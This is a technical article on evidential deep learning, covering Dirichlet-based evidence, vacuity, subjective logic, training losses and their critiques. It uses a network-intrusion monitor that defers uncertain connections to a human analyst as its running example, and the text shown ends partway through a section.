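# Evidential deep learning and decision-risk bounds for human-machine systems

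## The problem: when may a classifier decide alone?

Evidential deep learning (EDL) is a method of training neural-network classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An evidential classifier also outputs an amount of evidence for each class, a non-negative number that works like a count of supporting observations. These numbers determine a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the method so that a network could indicate that it lacks the evidence to classify an input, such as a picture of a cat given to a classifier of handwritten digits.

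People who run a classifier often care more about the consequences of its mistakes than about its accuracy. A risk bound is an upper limit, under stated assumptions, on the expected loss from letting the machine act on a case. In a human-machine system, the machine can handle the cases whose bound is acceptably low, leaving the rest to a person.

Suppose a monitor checks each connection entering a company's network. A connection may be benign, a probe (someone scanning for weak points), or an intrusion (someone breaking in). The monitor can allow the connection, block it, or send it to a human analyst. It can use only measurements, such as how long the connection lasted and how much data passed, and it can't measure the intentions of whoever is at the other end. Analysts don't have time to review most connections, so the difficulty is knowing which ones the monitor should decide alone.

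### What the probabilities leave out

A neural-network classifier computes one raw score per class. The usual last step is the softmax function, which turns the scores $u_1, \dots, u_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{u_i}}$$

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −10, −11 and −12 give the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it discards any information about the input that their overall level might carry. It also exaggerates those differences. Multiplying the gaps by five, to give scores of 10, 5 and 0, raises the top class's probability from 0.67 to 0.993. Sensoy and colleagues made both criticisms in 2018, arguing that the exponential inflates the winning class's probability and that this probability is meaningful only relative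 to the other classes on the list.

Training does not fix this. The standard objective, cross-entropy, penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class, which amounts to finding a single best estimate of the class probabilities. A single estimate has no spread, so a 0.9 based on thousands of similar training cases looks the same as a 0.9 based on none. And because the probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, the network cannot answer "none of these".

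### Confident and wrong

Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate the consequence with one image. They trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, with softmax on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, then tested it on a picture of the digit 1 as they rotated it counterclockwise from 0 to 180 degrees. At small angles, the network confidently and correctly classifies the picture as a 1. It classifies the picture as a 7 between 70 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, still with high confidence.

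When Sensoy and colleagues ran the same demonstration in 2018, the wrong answers were 2 and then 5, so the particular mistake probably depends on the training run, but the confidence in a wrong answer recurs. In Sensoy's online demonstration, *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, even a LeNet with about 98.9% accuracy on ordinary test digits fails between 60 and 130 degrees of rotation.

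A digit lying on its side is an out-of-distribution input for this network, meaning an input unlike those in its training data. The network's test accuracy of 98.9% was measured on upright digits and may not hold for other inputs.

One digit and one small network prove little, but *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a general argument. It covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function within each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the distance travelled, as they did when scores of 2, 1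 and 0 became 10, 5 and 0, so the top probability approaches 1. The proof holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have linear functions that differ only by a constant in the final region. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs cannot catch these cases, since their confidence is high.

The theorem does require inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. On real images, Hein and colleagues found a milder effect. Their digit network had an average top probability of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on pictures of clothing. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but not far enough, since a threshold that keeps 95% of the digits also lets through 37% of the letters. The problem may be worse for the monitor than for a digit classifier, because the amount of data in a connection has no natural ceiling. Unless the designers cap their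 measurements, an extreme connection closely resembles the case in the theorem.

Engineers can prevent overconfidence on inputs very far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones as inputs move away from the data. Unfamiliar inputs that are close to the training data seem harder to handle. Hein and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises confidence on noise images and their neighbours. For a classifier trained on digits, it cut the average top probability on images of clothing from 0.65 to 0.24, but on letters only from 0.82 to 0.75. An attack that imitates ordinary traffic is more like the letters, because it is also close to the training data.

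The general claim that neural networks are overconfident is out of date, though. The usual test is calibration, which requires about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence to be correct. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the newer ones tend to be underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt, a newer design, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with a gap of 0.038.

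Underconfidence is easy to correct on familiar data. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fitted constant before the softmax step, reduced ConvNeXt's gap to 0.016. On severely corrupted photographs, however, the same correction increased the gap of another new model, EVA, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and 0.034 at the highest. A plausible reason is that corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy. A model's underconfidence would partly offset this rise, and recalibration removes that underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues also found that results from ImageNet transferred poorly to four biomedical image collections, where both older and newer convolutional designs were better calibrated than transformers, so we can't assume that the results transfer to network traffic.

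Calibration is also an average over many predictions, so a classifier can be well calibrated over a year of traffic and still be confidently wrong about one connection. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two ordinary ImageNet test images that EfficientNet, a strong classifier of its day, misclassified. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

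### Two kinds of uncertainty

A person who speaks no Swahili would put the chances at fifty-fifty both that a tossed coin will land heads and that the Swahili word "kichwa" means head rather than tail. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use these examples to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The coin toss involves aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data one collects. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge, and a dictionary removes it.

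For a classifier, aleatoric uncertainty arises where classes overlap. An administrator scanning the company's own machines for weak points may produce exactly the same measurements as a hostile probe, and collecting more of these measurements will not separate the two. Epistemic uncertainty is high where training data is thin or absent, as when a newly installed type of device first connects. Denœux (2026) draws the same contrast in *Evidential Machine Learning* and argues that probabilistic classifiers do not distinguish overlapping classes from cases far from the data. For example, a softmax output of one half for benign and one half for probe could come from either situation.

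If the monitor had to allow or block every connection, the source of its uncertainty arguably wouldn't matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that a decision-maker who must choose now can often ignore it, and Bayesians use this point to defend working with plain probabilities. The argument is weaker when the decision-maker can refuse or delay, as the monitor can by referring a connection to the analyst. An analyst who sees only the same measurements can do no better than the network on the administrator's scan, but one with a maintenance calendar can settle it in a minute. The new device is different because an analyst may simply recognise it.

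The calendar also shows that aleatoric uncertainty "remains however much data one collects" only when the new data has the same form as the old. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part, because classes that overlap on the old measurements may separate on the new ones.

A worse problem with the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data could reduce, is that whether data helps depends on where it comes from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a small counterexample. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and labels can be observed at two places, A and B. At A, every label is a coin flip independent of the bit. At B, every label equals the bit. All the training data comes from A, and the task is to predict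 a label at B. The learner's uncertainty about that label is plainly a lack of knowledge, since one observation from B would remove it, but even a million observations from A would not reduce it.

Young's construction is artificial, but a monitor can face a similar situation. Another year of recordings from an office that has never had a certain kind of intrusion may contain nothing about what that intrusion looks like. Young also considers the case where a small fraction of the data does come from B. Learning is then possible, but the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. Epistemic uncertainty can usefully be defined as uncertainty that more data could reduce, as long as this means data of the right kind.

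Researchers do not fully agree on how to define epistemic uncertainty, either. *Position* (2025), a critique of the two-way split, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two models, which contradict each other. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain. A measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore needs a stated definition, and two methods can give different results without either being wrong.

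Some traffic fits none of the three classes. A misconfigured machine that floods the network, for example, is neither an attack nor quite benign. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the categories themselves are adequate. More labelled examples of benign traffic, probes and intrusions would not resolve this doubt, because the problem is the list of classes. At best, the classifier will assign such a connection little evidence for any class.

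### How likely, and how bad

Even perfect probabilities are not enough for the monitor to choose an action. The choice also depends on severity, the harm a given action does when a given class is the true one. Suppose two connections have the same slight chance of being an intrusion, but one leads to a printer in the lobby and the other to the payroll database. Allowing the printer connection is sensible, but allowing the payroll connection may not be, because an intrusion there would do more harm.

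Severity alone is not enough either. Any connection might be an intrusion, so a monitor that used only the worst possible outcome would block everything and leave the company without a network. The decision has to combine severity and probability in the expected cost, which weights the severities of an action, usually set out in a table, by the probabilities of the classes. (Many papers call this quantity risk.) Sensoy and colleagues (2024) argue that one error can do far more harm than many successes do good, and they cite a fatal 2016 crash in which an autonomous car's vision system mistook a truck for bright sky. A classifier that accounts for cost may pass over the most probable class if acting on it wrongly would be too dangerous.

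In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and define uncertainty in terms of loss. They argue that the literature uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities, and that one should start with the decision and the loss attached to each outcome. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action. On this view, two companies with identical beliefs about a connection can have different uncertainty because they stand to lose different things. This is a good reason to distrust any uncertainty score designed without a decision in mind.

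But an expected cost is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Bickford Smith and colleagues state that choosing the best action under one's beliefs implies nothing about whether those beliefs match reality. The classifier confidently reads the sideways 1 as a 7, so the calculation gives acting on that label a low expected cost. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is useless because the label is wrong. An upper limit on the expected cost is more useful here than a single figure, provided the limit rises when there is little evidence.

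The monitor's decision therefore involves several steps. The network outputs evidence for each class, and the company specifies how severe each possible error would be. Together, these give a risk bound for each action. The routing step compares each bound with the risk the company will tolerate, then either lets the monitor act or sends the connection to the analyst. Review helps only if the analyst makes better decisions than the monitor would have made.

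## How evidential deep learning produces evidence and uncertainty

Turning an ordinary classifier into an evidential one requires changing only the network's last step and the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimizes. The new last step outputs an amount of support for each class, and the new loss is supposed to teach the network when that amount should be small.

### From scores to evidence

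Like an ordinary classifier, an evidential network computes one raw score per class. It then applies a non-negative function to each score separately, instead of softmax, and the result for class $k$ is the evidence $e_k$. In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero.

Because the function acts on each score separately, the overall level of the scores matters. ReLU turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into evidence of 2, 1 and 0, but it turns scores of −10, −11 and −12 into zero evidence for every class, even though softmax gives both sets of scores the same probabilities.

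ReLU is flat below zero, so if a training example gets only negative scores, small changes to the network don't change the example's evidence and the network learns nothing from it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, describe a comparison in which ReLU did worst, softplus (a smooth relative of ReLU that always stays above zero) did better, and the exponential function did best. Most recent work uses softplus or the exponential. But the exponential brings back some of the exaggeration that critics dislike in softmax, since raising a score by one multiplies the evidence by about 2.7.

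The next step adds one to each amount of evidence and sums the results:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

The numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Its density at a set of class probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ is

$$D(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

where $B(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. With no evidence, every parameter is 1 and every exponent is 0, so the density is flat and all sets of class probabilities are equally likely. Each unit of evidence for class $k$ multiplies the density by another factor of $p_k$. Bayes' rule prescribes the same update after one observation of class $k$, and for this reason one can read evidence as a count.

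Gao and colleagues suggest that "observation" might be a better word than "evidence", which already has another meaning in Bayesian statistics. The formulas treat the network's outputs as counts, though the network doesn't actually count anything.

The Dirichlet distribution determines the mean and variance of each class's probability, the belief mass of each class, and the vacuity $v$.

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad v = \frac{K}{S}$$

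The mean probabilities replace the softmax probabilities. Belief mass is the share of total support assigned to a particular class, and vacuity is the share not assigned to any class, so the belief masses and vacuity sum to one.

### Two alerts with the same probabilities

Suppose the network monitor raises alerts on two connections. Alert A has evidence of 79 for benign, 9 for probe and 9 for intrusion. Alert B has evidence of 7 for benign and 0 for the other two classes.

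| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 79, 9, 9 | 7, 0, 0 |
| Dirichlet parameters | 80, 10, 10 | 8, 1, 1 |
| Sum $S$ | 100 | 10 |
| Mean probabilities | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the intrusion probability | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Belief masses | 0.79, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.70, 0, 0 |
| Vacuity | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A monitor given only the mean probabilities would have to treat the two alerts alike. If we read evidence as counts, alert A is like having seen 97 similar connections, of which 79 were benign, 9 were probes and 9 were intrusions. Alert B is like having seen seven, all benign. The 10% chance of intrusion comes mostly from the evidence in A, but in B it comes entirely from the count of one that the formula adds to every class.

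Alert B's Dirichlet distribution is wider than alert A's. It gives a 13% chance that the true probability of intrusion is above 0.2, compared with about 0.3% for alert A.

Vacuity depends only on the total amount of evidence, so it doesn't measure conflict within that evidence. Evidence of 9, 9 and 9 for three classes and no evidence at all both give each class a probability of one third, but vacuity is 0.10 in the first case and 1 in the second. Gao and colleagues separately measure the conflict among well-supported classes, which they call dissonance. Ideally, an administrator's scan that looks just like a hostile probe would get plenty of evidence for both the benign and probe classes, and a newly installed type of device would get little evidence for any class.

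### Where belief mass and vacuity come from

The idea of setting aside a share of support for "I don't know" comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory that dates from the 1960s and 1970s. It divides a total of one among sets of possibilities, rather than among individual possibilities as ordinary probability does. Denœux defines the mass of a set as the probability that all we know from the evidence is that the truth lies in that set. Mass on the full set of classes therefore favours no class over another.

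The theory gives any statement a belief, which is the total mass of the sets that imply it, and a plausibility, which is the total mass of the sets compatible with it. For the statement "this is an intrusion", alert A has a belief of 0.09 and a plausibility of 0.12, while alert B has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.30. The mean probability of 0.1 lies between belief and plausibility for both alerts, but B's range is ten times as wide.

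Standard EDL uses only a small part of this theory, since it assigns mass to single classes and to the full list of classes, but not to smaller groups of classes. For an administrator's scan, some mass should arguably go to the pair "benign or probe". Gao and colleagues describe a variant, the hyper-evidential neural network, that can assign mass to such groups.

Subjective logic, a later formalism built on Dempster–Shafer theory, supplies the link to the Dirichlet distribution. An opinion in subjective logic consists of the belief masses, the vacuity, and a base rate $a_k$ for each class, which is how common one takes the class to be before looking at the case. To get a probability, one shares out the vacuity according to the base rates:

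$$\hat{p}_k = b_k + a_k v$$

For an intrusion in alert B, this gives $0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.30 = 0.1$, the same as the Dirichlet mean. The matching Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + a_k W$, where $W$ is a prior weight that sets how much evidence is needed to outweigh the base rates. Sensoy and colleagues set every base rate to $1/K$ and $W$ to $K$, which makes $a_k W$ equal to one.

Subjective logic requires neither choice, and both affect the results. Equal base rates are an odd starting point because nearly all traffic on a company's network is benign. If the designers set the base rates to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and kept $W$ at 3, alert B's probability of intrusion would fall from 0.1 to 0.003, while its vacuity would stay at 0.30. Equal base rates may well be safer, since they keep a poorly understood connection from looking harmless, but the designers have to choose them deliberately.

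Setting $W$ to the number of classes makes vacuity hard to compare between classifiers. Suppose a network has 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others. Its vacuity is 0.07 with three classes, 0.20 with ten and 0.96 with a thousand. A threshold that works for the monitor would be useless for a classifier with many more classes. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, call the 1 added to each class's evidence a heuristic that lacked a mathematical justification, and offer a justification for their own repaired version of EDL. Another variant in the survey makes $W$ a tunable setting.

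### Training the network to withhold evidence

Training data contains labels but no amounts of evidence, so the network has to learn indirectly, through the loss function, to assign 79 units to alert A and only seven to alert B.

Let $y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A natural loss is the squared difference between these values and the class probabilities. An evidential network gives a whole distribution over class probabilities, so Sensoy and colleagues average the squared difference over that distribution. Since the mean of a squared quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance, the result splits into two terms:

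$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \underbrace{(y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{\frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}}_{\text{variance}}$$

The error term depends only on the mean probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues prove that it falls when evidence for the true class increases or when evidence for the strongest wrong class decreases. The variance term shrinks as the total evidence grows. It is smaller than the error term for every class, which they take to mean that fitting the labels has priority over reducing the variance.

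These two terms alone would not teach a network to hold back. If it keeps the proportions the same and outputs more evidence, the error stays put and the variance falls, so the loss goes down whether or not the answer is right. The full loss therefore has a third term, a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda_t \, \mathrm{KL}\big[D(p \mid \tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, D(p \mid 1, \dots, 1)\big], \qquad \lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$$

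Here $\tilde{\alpha}$ is the set of Dirichlet parameters with the true class's parameter reset to 1, which removes the evidence for the right answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty compares the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\tilde{\alpha}$ to the flat one, so it is zero when the wrong classes have no evidence and grows as their evidence increases.

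Working out the three terms for the two alerts, first if the connection is really benign and then if it is really an intrusion, gives these values:

| Alert and true class | Error | Variance | KL penalty at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, benign | 0.06 | 0.003 | 2.20 |
| B, benign | 0.06 | 0.031 | 0 |
| A, intrusion | 1.46 | 0.003 | 4.85 |
| B, intrusion | 1.46 | 0.031 | 1.93 |

Without the penalty, alert A has a slightly lower loss than B even when both connections are intrusions. With it, the loss for a wrong prediction is 6.31 for A and 3.42 for B. A network that can't classify a training example correctly can now lower its loss by reducing its evidence.

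Even when the connection really is benign, alert A still incurs a penalty of 2.20, because it has nine units of evidence for each of the other two classes. Where classes overlap, that evidence may be accurate, so the loss discourages a well-supported prediction that such a connection is probably benign but sometimes not. Tang and colleagues object that the penalty never applies to evidence for the true class, so a network can inflate that evidence without limit. Both points matter for whether evidence can measure what a model doesn't know.

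The weight $\lambda_t$ increases with the epoch $t$ (the number of passes through the training data) until it reaches its full value at epoch 10. Early in training, a network misclassifies many examples that it will later get right. A full-strength penalty at that stage would push the network towards zero evidence on those examples before it learned to classify them.

Sensoy and colleagues also tried averaging the usual cross-entropy loss over the Dirichlet distribution, and a loss based on the logarithm of the true class's mean probability. Both produced excessively high belief masses and trained less stably than the squared error. However, the survey by Gao and colleagues describes later systems for recognising unfamiliar actions and spotting anomalies in video that use the logarithmic loss without the KL penalty. "Evidential deep learning" therefore covers several training objectives,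 and a result for one may not hold for another.

In the 2018 experiments, the new loss reduced accuracy little or not at all. On MNIST digits, the evidential network was 99.3% accurate and the softmax network 99.4%. On five categories of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the evidential network was 83% accurate and the softmax network 76%. These results may slightly understate the evidential network's accuracy, since predictions with a vacuity of 1, which are in effect non-answers, can count as errors. On the rotated digit 1, which the softmax network confidently misclassified, the evidential network's class probabilities drop sharply and its uncertainty rises beyond about 50 degrees.

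Sensoy and colleagues also discarded predictions whose vacuity was above a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, accuracy on the remaining predictions rose to 100%. This result is encouraging for a monitor that can pass hard cases to an analyst, but the benefit depends on how many predictions remain.

### Converting a trained classifier

A classifier can take weeks to train. In their 2024 paper, Sensoy and colleagues tested whether the evidential loss could convert an already trained network into an evidential one without starting again. They took publicly available networks that had been trained for 360 to 500 epochs on the image collections CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (similar photographs in 100 other categories) or ImageNet. They then trained each network for ten more epochs on its original data, with the evidential loss and a very small step size.

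They computed evidence as the exponential of the network's scores, capping the scores at 10 so that large values early in training would not cause numerical errors. The cap limits evidence to about 22,000 units per class. They ignored the cap when computing corrections to the network, because scores above it would otherwise produce no correction.

They measured uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_k \hat{p}_k \log \hat{p}_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and $\log K$, its maximum, when the classes are equally likely. For each group of predictions, they plotted the fraction with entropy below each possible level, took the area under the curve, and divided it by $\log K$. The result equals one minus the ratio of the average entropy to $\log K$. A value of 1 means every prediction is completely confident, and 0 means every prediction is spread evenly over the classes. A good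 classifier should score high on the predictions it gets right and low on those it gets wrong and on out-of-distribution inputs.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Measure on correct predictions | Measure on wrong predictions | Measure on out-of-distribution inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, before | 0.952 | 0.974 | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| CIFAR10, after | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR100, before | 0.751 | 0.849 | 0.636 | 0.550 |
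| CIFAR100, after | 0.744 | 0.801 | 0.195 | 0.104 |
| ImageNet, before | 0.777 | 0.815 | 0.601 | 0.475 |
| ImageNet, after | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.357 | 0.302 |

For CIFAR10, average entropy on wrong predictions rose from 22% of the maximum to about 63%. On images from CIFAR100, which belong to none of CIFAR10's ten categories, it rose from 24% to about 58%. On correct predictions, it rose only from 3% to 5%. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

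The results compare each network with its own starting point, so they don't show whether ten extra epochs with another loss that discourages confidence would have had the same effect. But on ImageNet, confidence in wrong predictions fell sharply while confidence in correct ones rose very slightly, so the networks did not simply become less confident in everything.

A more important limitation, at least for the monitor, is that entropy depends only on the mean probabilities. Alerts A and B have the same entropy, 58% of the maximum. Sensoy and colleagues chose entropy in 2018 to compare EDL fairly with competing methods, which don't calculate vacuity. As a result, most of their evidence for EDL's uncertainty estimates concerns how evenly the probabilities are spread, and much less concerns vacuity, the quantity that distinguishes the two alerts.

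The 2024 paper also combines classifiers. Softmax probabilities from two networks with different lists of classes are hard to combine, because each set is relative to its own list. Evidence has an absolute scale, so one can put the two sets of Dirichlet parameters side by side and treat them as a single distribution over all the classes. Pooling the raw scores of the original CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 networks gave 62.4% accuracy over the 110 classes, and calibrating the scores first did not help. Combining the converted networks gave 73.5%.

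Entropy also separated right answers from wrong ones better in the converted pair of joined networks than in the original pair. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the converted pair scored 0.782 and the original pair 0.323. A company could use the same approach to add a classifier for newly discovered kinds of attack without retraining the old one, if the two classifiers produce evidence on a comparable scale.

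### What the alternatives cost

Most alternatives to EDL use more than one network to estimate uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately on the same task and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Standard dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step during training. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing so after training, runs the same input several times, and measures how much the answers vary.

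| Method | Networks to train | Runs per input | Needs out-of-distribution training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | One | One | No |
| Deep ensemble | Several | One per network | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One, with dropout layers | Several | No |
| Prior Network | One | One | Yes |

In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) timed three of these methods on nine small prediction tasks, using five runs for dropout and five networks for the ensemble. The evidential network took between 0.84 and 1.18 milliseconds per prediction, dropout between 2.93 and 3.45, and the ensemble between 3.32 and 3.80. They ran the five samples in parallel to speed up dropout and the ensemble, so the gap could be wider on hardware that can't do this. The ensemble also takes about five times as much training and memory. These differences matter for a monitor, which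 may have to check thousands of connections a second, but not much for a system that makes a few hundred predictions a day.

EDL takes less computation than Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble, but it is only useful if its uncertainty estimates are about as good. In the 2018 tests, dropout was slightly more accurate than EDL on the five CIFAR10 categories, at 84%, and the ensemble was less accurate, at 79%. EDL produced higher entropy than either on letters and on the unseen CIFAR10 categories. When Sensoy and colleagues altered the digit images slightly to cause mistakes, dropout remained the most accurate but was overconfident in its errors, while EDL made more errors but was very uncertain about them. EDL's behavior may be preferable in a system with a human reviewer.

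Denœux reports a comparison of methods for outlining lymphomas on medical scans. An evidential network had a calibration error of 0.050, against 0.053 for dropout and 0.063 for an ensemble, and all three outlined the tumours about equally well. His network learns a set of typical examples, called prototypes, and each prototype contributes less evidence the further an input is from it, so evidence must fade far from the prototypes. Standard EDL has no such mechanism, and its behaviour far from the training data depends on what it learned.

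Prior Networks are the models most similar to EDL. They also output a Dirichlet distribution in one run, and *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) notes that their uncertainty can be calculated directly, without the extra computation of an ensemble. The main difference is in the training data. A Prior Network is trained to give a concentrated distribution on familiar inputs and a flat one on out-of-distribution inputs, so its training data must include both. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives the example of training a CIFAR10 classifier with CIFAR100 images as the out-of-distribution inputs.

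This direct instruction helps if the unfamiliar inputs that appear later resemble the ones in the training set. But Amini and colleagues note that choosing that set is difficult. The designers of a monitor would need examples of traffic unlike anything they expect, and an attacker has no reason to send traffic that resembles those examples. EDL avoids this problem by training only on familiar inputs, so training never directly checks the network's output on unfamiliar ones. Researchers found that the original EDL could remain confident on out-of-distribution data, so several variants listed by Gao and colleagues add such data to training.

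### Predicting quantities, and current uses

Some predictions are numbers instead of classes, such as how many megabytes a connection will transfer. Amini and colleagues extended the evidential approach to this case, which statisticians call regression. They assume that the true value follows a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, and they train the network to output four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that define a distribution over possible bell curves. The formulas are then

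$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

The number $\nu$ acts as a count of imaginary observations behind the predicted mean, much like evidence in classification. With $\beta = 8$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\nu = 2$, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 2. Raising $\nu$ to 20 leaves the aleatoric variance at 4 and cuts the epistemic variance to 0.2. The loss includes a penalty equal to the size of the error times $2\nu + \alpha$, so an error adds more to the loss when the network has output more evidence.

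Amini and colleagues tested the method on estimating depth from a single photograph, using over 27,000 indoor images for training. Its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its uncertainty rose on outdoor driving scenes, which were absent from its training data. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) applies the same approach to amplitudes in particle physics. However, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites an analysis by Meinert and colleagues in which the loss has a degenerate optimum, so the method's good results may be a by-product of how training proceeds.

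Gao and colleagues cover uses of evidential classifiers in medical imaging, self-driving vehicles, video analysis, language processing, chemistry and physics. Tang and colleagues add more recent work on retrieving medical images and combining data from a vehicle's sensors. Some of these systems use uncertainty much as the monitor would. One predicts what a pedestrian intends to do and discards predictions that are too uncertain. Sensoy and colleagues describe another, in which a robot uses the uncertainty of its own decisions to learn a task with less human feedback.

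Several systems combine evidence from different sources with Dempster's rule, which multiplies the sources' masses, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest. The rule can mislead when sources conflict. Suppose one of the company's sensors assigns a belief of 0.7 to benign and another assigns 0.7 to intrusion, each with a vacuity of 0.30. The combined belief is 0.41 for each class, and the vacuity falls to 0.18. Although the sensors disagree, a policy that sends only high-vacuity cases to the analyst would now be less likely to send this one.

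Gao and colleagues report that standard EDL performs poorly in named entity recognition, where a program marks the names in a text, because most words are not names. Researchers responded by weighting the classes differently in the loss. Network traffic has the same class imbalance, so the monitor would probably need a similar correction.

Large language models fit the formulas even less easily. They choose each fragment of text from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. If each entry counts as a class and the prior weight equals the number of classes, a vocabulary of 100,000 entries requires 100,000 units of evidence to reduce vacuity to one half. Because many fragments can begin an equally correct answer, evidence spread over several of them may reflect a choice of wording rather than doubt about the facts.

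## Does the evidence measure what the model does not know?

The case for using vacuity as a measure of epistemic uncertainty rests on four premises:

1. The loss is lowest when the amount of evidence fits what the network has seen.
2. Vacuity falls as the network sees more relevant data.
3. Overlap between classes does not raise vacuity by itself.
4. Inputs unlike the training data receive little evidence.

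Mathematical results since 2022 count against the claims about the loss and about data. Whether unfamiliar inputs receive little evidence has to be tested by experiment, and the results vary greatly between data sets.

### More evidence always lowers the squared error

Suppose many connections share the same measurements, and 80% of them are benign, 10% are probes and 10% are intrusions. Suppose also that the network's mean prediction already matches these proportions, which we can write as $q = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. Averaged over the true labels, the squared-error part of the EDL loss is

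$$\sum_k q_k(1-q_k) + \sum_k \frac{q_k(1-q_k)}{S+1} = 0.34 + \frac{0.34}{S+1}$$

This is about 0.371 at $S = 10$, the total for alert B, and 0.343 at $S = 100$, the total for alert A. The constant 0.34 comes from the overlap between the classes, and no prediction can remove it. The other part shrinks as $S$ grows. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so raising $S$ to 1,000 lowers the loss by the same amount for a network trained on ten such connections as for one trained on ten thousand.

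Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the problem is general. Their criteria for a loss are that the uncertainty of the best-scoring prediction falls, on average, as the sample grows, and that with unlimited data the prediction settles on the true class probabilities with no uncertainty left. They then consider any loss that averages an ordinary loss over a distribution of class probabilities. If the ordinary loss is convex, as squared error and cross-entropy are, its average over a distribution is never lower than its value at the distribution's mean, so putting all the weight on that mean always scores at least as well as spreading it out.

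Their example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. The best-scoring prediction is a two-thirds chance of heads with unlimited evidence, both after three tosses with two heads and after 3,000 tosses with 2,000 heads.

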